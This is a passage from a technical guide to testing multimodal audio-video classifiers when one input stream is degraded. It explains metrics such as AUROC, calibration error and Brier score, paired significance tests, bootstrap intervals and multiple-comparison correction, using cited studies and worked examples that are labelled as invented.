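With many classes, accuracy depends on how the classes rank within each clip, while mean average precision depends on how the clips rank within each class. If damage lowers the score for "dog" by the same amount in every clip, the ranking of clips for "dog" stays the same, but another class may now come first in many clips. CAV-MAE lost 30 points of accuracy on VGGSound-2C but only 17.9 points of mean average precision on AudioSet-2C. Maharana and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the metric and partly to AudioSet's noisier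 training clips. Reporting both metrics on one dataset would show how much the metric contributes.

### When scores shift past a fixed threshold

Many systems raise an alarm when a score passes a threshold chosen on clean data. AUROC doesn't depend on that threshold, only on how the scores rank the examples. If damage to the inputs shifts every score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but the system may raise far more or far fewer alarms.

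In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 clips contain an emergency. On clean clips, scores average 2 for emergencies and 0 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the threshold is 1.

| Scores | AUROC | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92 | 16 | 143 | 84.1% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.92 | 50 | 20 | 93.0% |
| All higher by 1 | 0.92 | 2 | 450 | 54.8% |

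In the second row, accuracy rises by nine points even though missed emergencies triple, because false alarms were the more common mistake. Damage to one stream is enough to cause this. If late fusion averages two scores, noise that lowers the sound score by 2 in every clip lowers the fused score by 1.

AUROC falls a little if only some clips are damaged. For example, if damage lowers the scores of half the clips, AUROC is about 0.90 over the whole set but still 0.92 within each half. A tester who sees only the overall figure could mistake the shift in scores for a small loss of ranking ability.

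Leung and colleagues found such a shift when they added 20 milligrams per decilitre to every glucose reading. AUROC and average precision showed no notable drop, but at a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model detects) fell substantially because the readings looked safer than they were. Random noise created apparent sudden drops in glucose, so sensitivity rose and specificity (the share of negative cases that the model correctly does not flag) fell sharply. AUROC and average precision also fell with random noise.

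*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) studied a breast-cancer detector on scanners it hadn't been trained for. Its AUROC held up, but its balance of sensitivity and specificity changed. On one scanner, Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was only 0.295. The researchers then mapped the new scanner's scores onto the distribution of scores from the original scanner, without using any diagnoses, and the index rose to 0.651. The mapping keeps the scores in order, so the improvement came entirely from undoing the shift in scores. On two other scanners, the index stayed within 0.005 of its original value because a gain in either sensitivity or specificity offset a loss in the other.

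Both studies used a single kind of input. The correction would be harder to apply to a classifier if only one clip in ten had a noisy soundtrack, because the overall distribution of scores would hardly change and someone would first have to pick out the noisy clips. The correction also assumes that positive cases are about as common in the new data as in the old.

For a classifier that raises alarms, the tester should set the threshold on clean validation clips, keep it unchanged, and report misses and false alarms for every condition.

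### Calibration

A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To measure the expected calibration error, the tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b of the N predictions fall in bin b. The tester has to compute this separately for each condition. Suppose a classifier always has 80% confidence and is right on 90% of clean clips and 70% of damaged ones. The error is 10 points in each condition, but zero if the tester pools equal numbers of both.

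Calibration can deteriorate while ranking stays good. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested medical image encoders and found that two of them still separated the classes well on a set of skin images when the images were corrupted, but their calibration error rose by 9.4 and 11.3 points. Across 43 combinations of encoder and data, the loss of ranking ability and the loss of calibration had a correlation of 0.63, so one accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

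Few studies seem to have measured a fused classifier's calibration with one degraded stream. Yang and Yang did so with noisy speech and found that calibration error hardly changed, but they used a separate classifier for each noise level, an easier condition than most deployed classifiers face. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Entropy-Gated Contrastive Fusion* (2025) reports that the calibration error of an image-and-caption classifier rose from 0.9 to 2.0 points when half of the inputs were masked, but this tests missing streams rather than degraded ones.

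The rises in confidence that Ma and colleagues found make poor calibration likely, but they didn't measure calibration error for each damaged stream.

Recalibrating a classifier on clean data won't necessarily correct its confidence on damaged inputs. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant. Suppose a two-class classifier is always 90% confident, but is right on 90% of clean clips and 70% of noisy ones. Dividing the log-odds by 2.6 lowers its confidence to 70%, which is correct for the noisy clips but too low for the clean ones, and no other constant suits both. In *CRS-Bench*, recalibration reduced calibration error by 54 to 77% without changing the ranking, and it can't restore ranking ability lost to damage.

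A model can have a good AUROC and still give poor probabilities, even on clean data. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In the enlarged-heart test, Palo and colleagues' method scored 0.218, while DrFuse, a competing method with nearly the same AUROC, scored 0.153. Predicting 75.3% for every patient, the share who had an enlarged heart, would score 0.186. Palo and colleagues warn against treating their Brier scores as a measure of calibration, because they weighted the two classes unequally in training. Anyone who wanted to use the probabilities would have to recalibrate them first.

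Calibration errors calculated separately for each class are easy to misread. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that the calibration error of MedFuse, a clinical classifier, averaged 2.2 points overall but 71.8 points among positive cases and 19.8 among negative ones. The paper treats this as hidden miscalibration, but with about 22% positive cases, a perfectly calibrated model could produce almost the same two class figures. When the calculation includes only positive cases, every outcome is 1, so a justified prediction of 30% counts as an error of 70 points.

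### How much of a difference is chance

Two conditions tested on the same clips need a paired test, such as McNemar's test, which uses only the clips where the two results differ. In the earlier example, removing a noisy stream corrected 90 of 1,000 clips and made 70 others wrong, a net gain of 2 points. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. If removal had corrected 25 clips and made 5 wrong, the gain would also be 2 points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000. An unpaired comparison of the two accuracies would give the same result in both cases.

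A bootstrap gives an interval for the size of a loss. Kang and colleagues first average each question's results over the random draws of damage. They then draw 273 questions at random from the original 273, with repeats allowed, and recompute the score. They do this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. At 80% accuracy, the interval extends nearly 5 points either way. With the 14,046 clips of VGGSound-2C, it would extend less than 1 point.

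The tester should resample units that are independent of each other. Palo and colleagues' mortality test set has 8,764 observations, but they come from 1,298 patients and include only 246 positive cases. Resampling single observations would make the confidence interval too narrow, so it is better to resample whole patients. For video data, the equivalent unit is the source video.

Results also vary between training runs. Palo and colleagues compared their method with Flex-MoE over five runs of each, with streams missing. Their method led in every run, by 0.4 to 2.7 points of AUROC, and by 1.55 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 2.88). The interval accounts for variation between training runs but not for the choice of patients, because every run used the same test set. A full estimate of the uncertainty would resample both runs and patients.

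Some published gains are smaller than this kind of variation. When Ma and colleagues added the heaviest noise to the second stream of Animal, their training penalty raised accuracy from 68.5% to 72.4%. The standard deviations between runs were 9.7 and 8.4 points. Even assuming ten runs, the most they report using, the gain is less than one standard error.

Testing many conditions produces false findings. If a tester tried 14 kinds of damage on 14 models and none had any effect, about 10 of the 196 tests would still give p-values below 0.05. Kang and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction within each block of comparisons. With m tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. For example, of the six invented p-values 0.004, 0.009, 0.012, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, five are below 0.05, but only the first three pass, because the fourth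 would have to be below 0.0167.

When a test covers many conditions, the worst result tends to overstate the true loss, because it is probably partly due to chance. Testing that condition again on new clips gives a fairer figure. A loss that isn't statistically significant may still be large. If the measured loss is 0.5 points and the confidence interval runs from −2 to 3, the test hasn't ruled out a loss of 3 points.

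### Claims that a single-stream test can and can't support

With the controls described here, a test of the platform's classifier can support claims such as these:

- With traffic noise at 10 dB and an intact picture, accuracy falls by a stated number of points, within a stated interval.
- The classifier does better, or worse, with the noisy soundtrack than with none.
- One classifier gets more of the same damaged clips right than another.
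- At the threshold in use, noise causes a stated number of extra misses and false alarms.

It can't support these:

- The classifier is robust to noise in general, including kinds and levels outside the test.
- It will cope when sound and picture are both bad, or when someone designs the damage to fool it.
- A particular fusion method explains its advantage, if the encoders or the training data also differ.
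- It will fail on a given share of real uploads, unless the tester also knows how common each kind of damage is.
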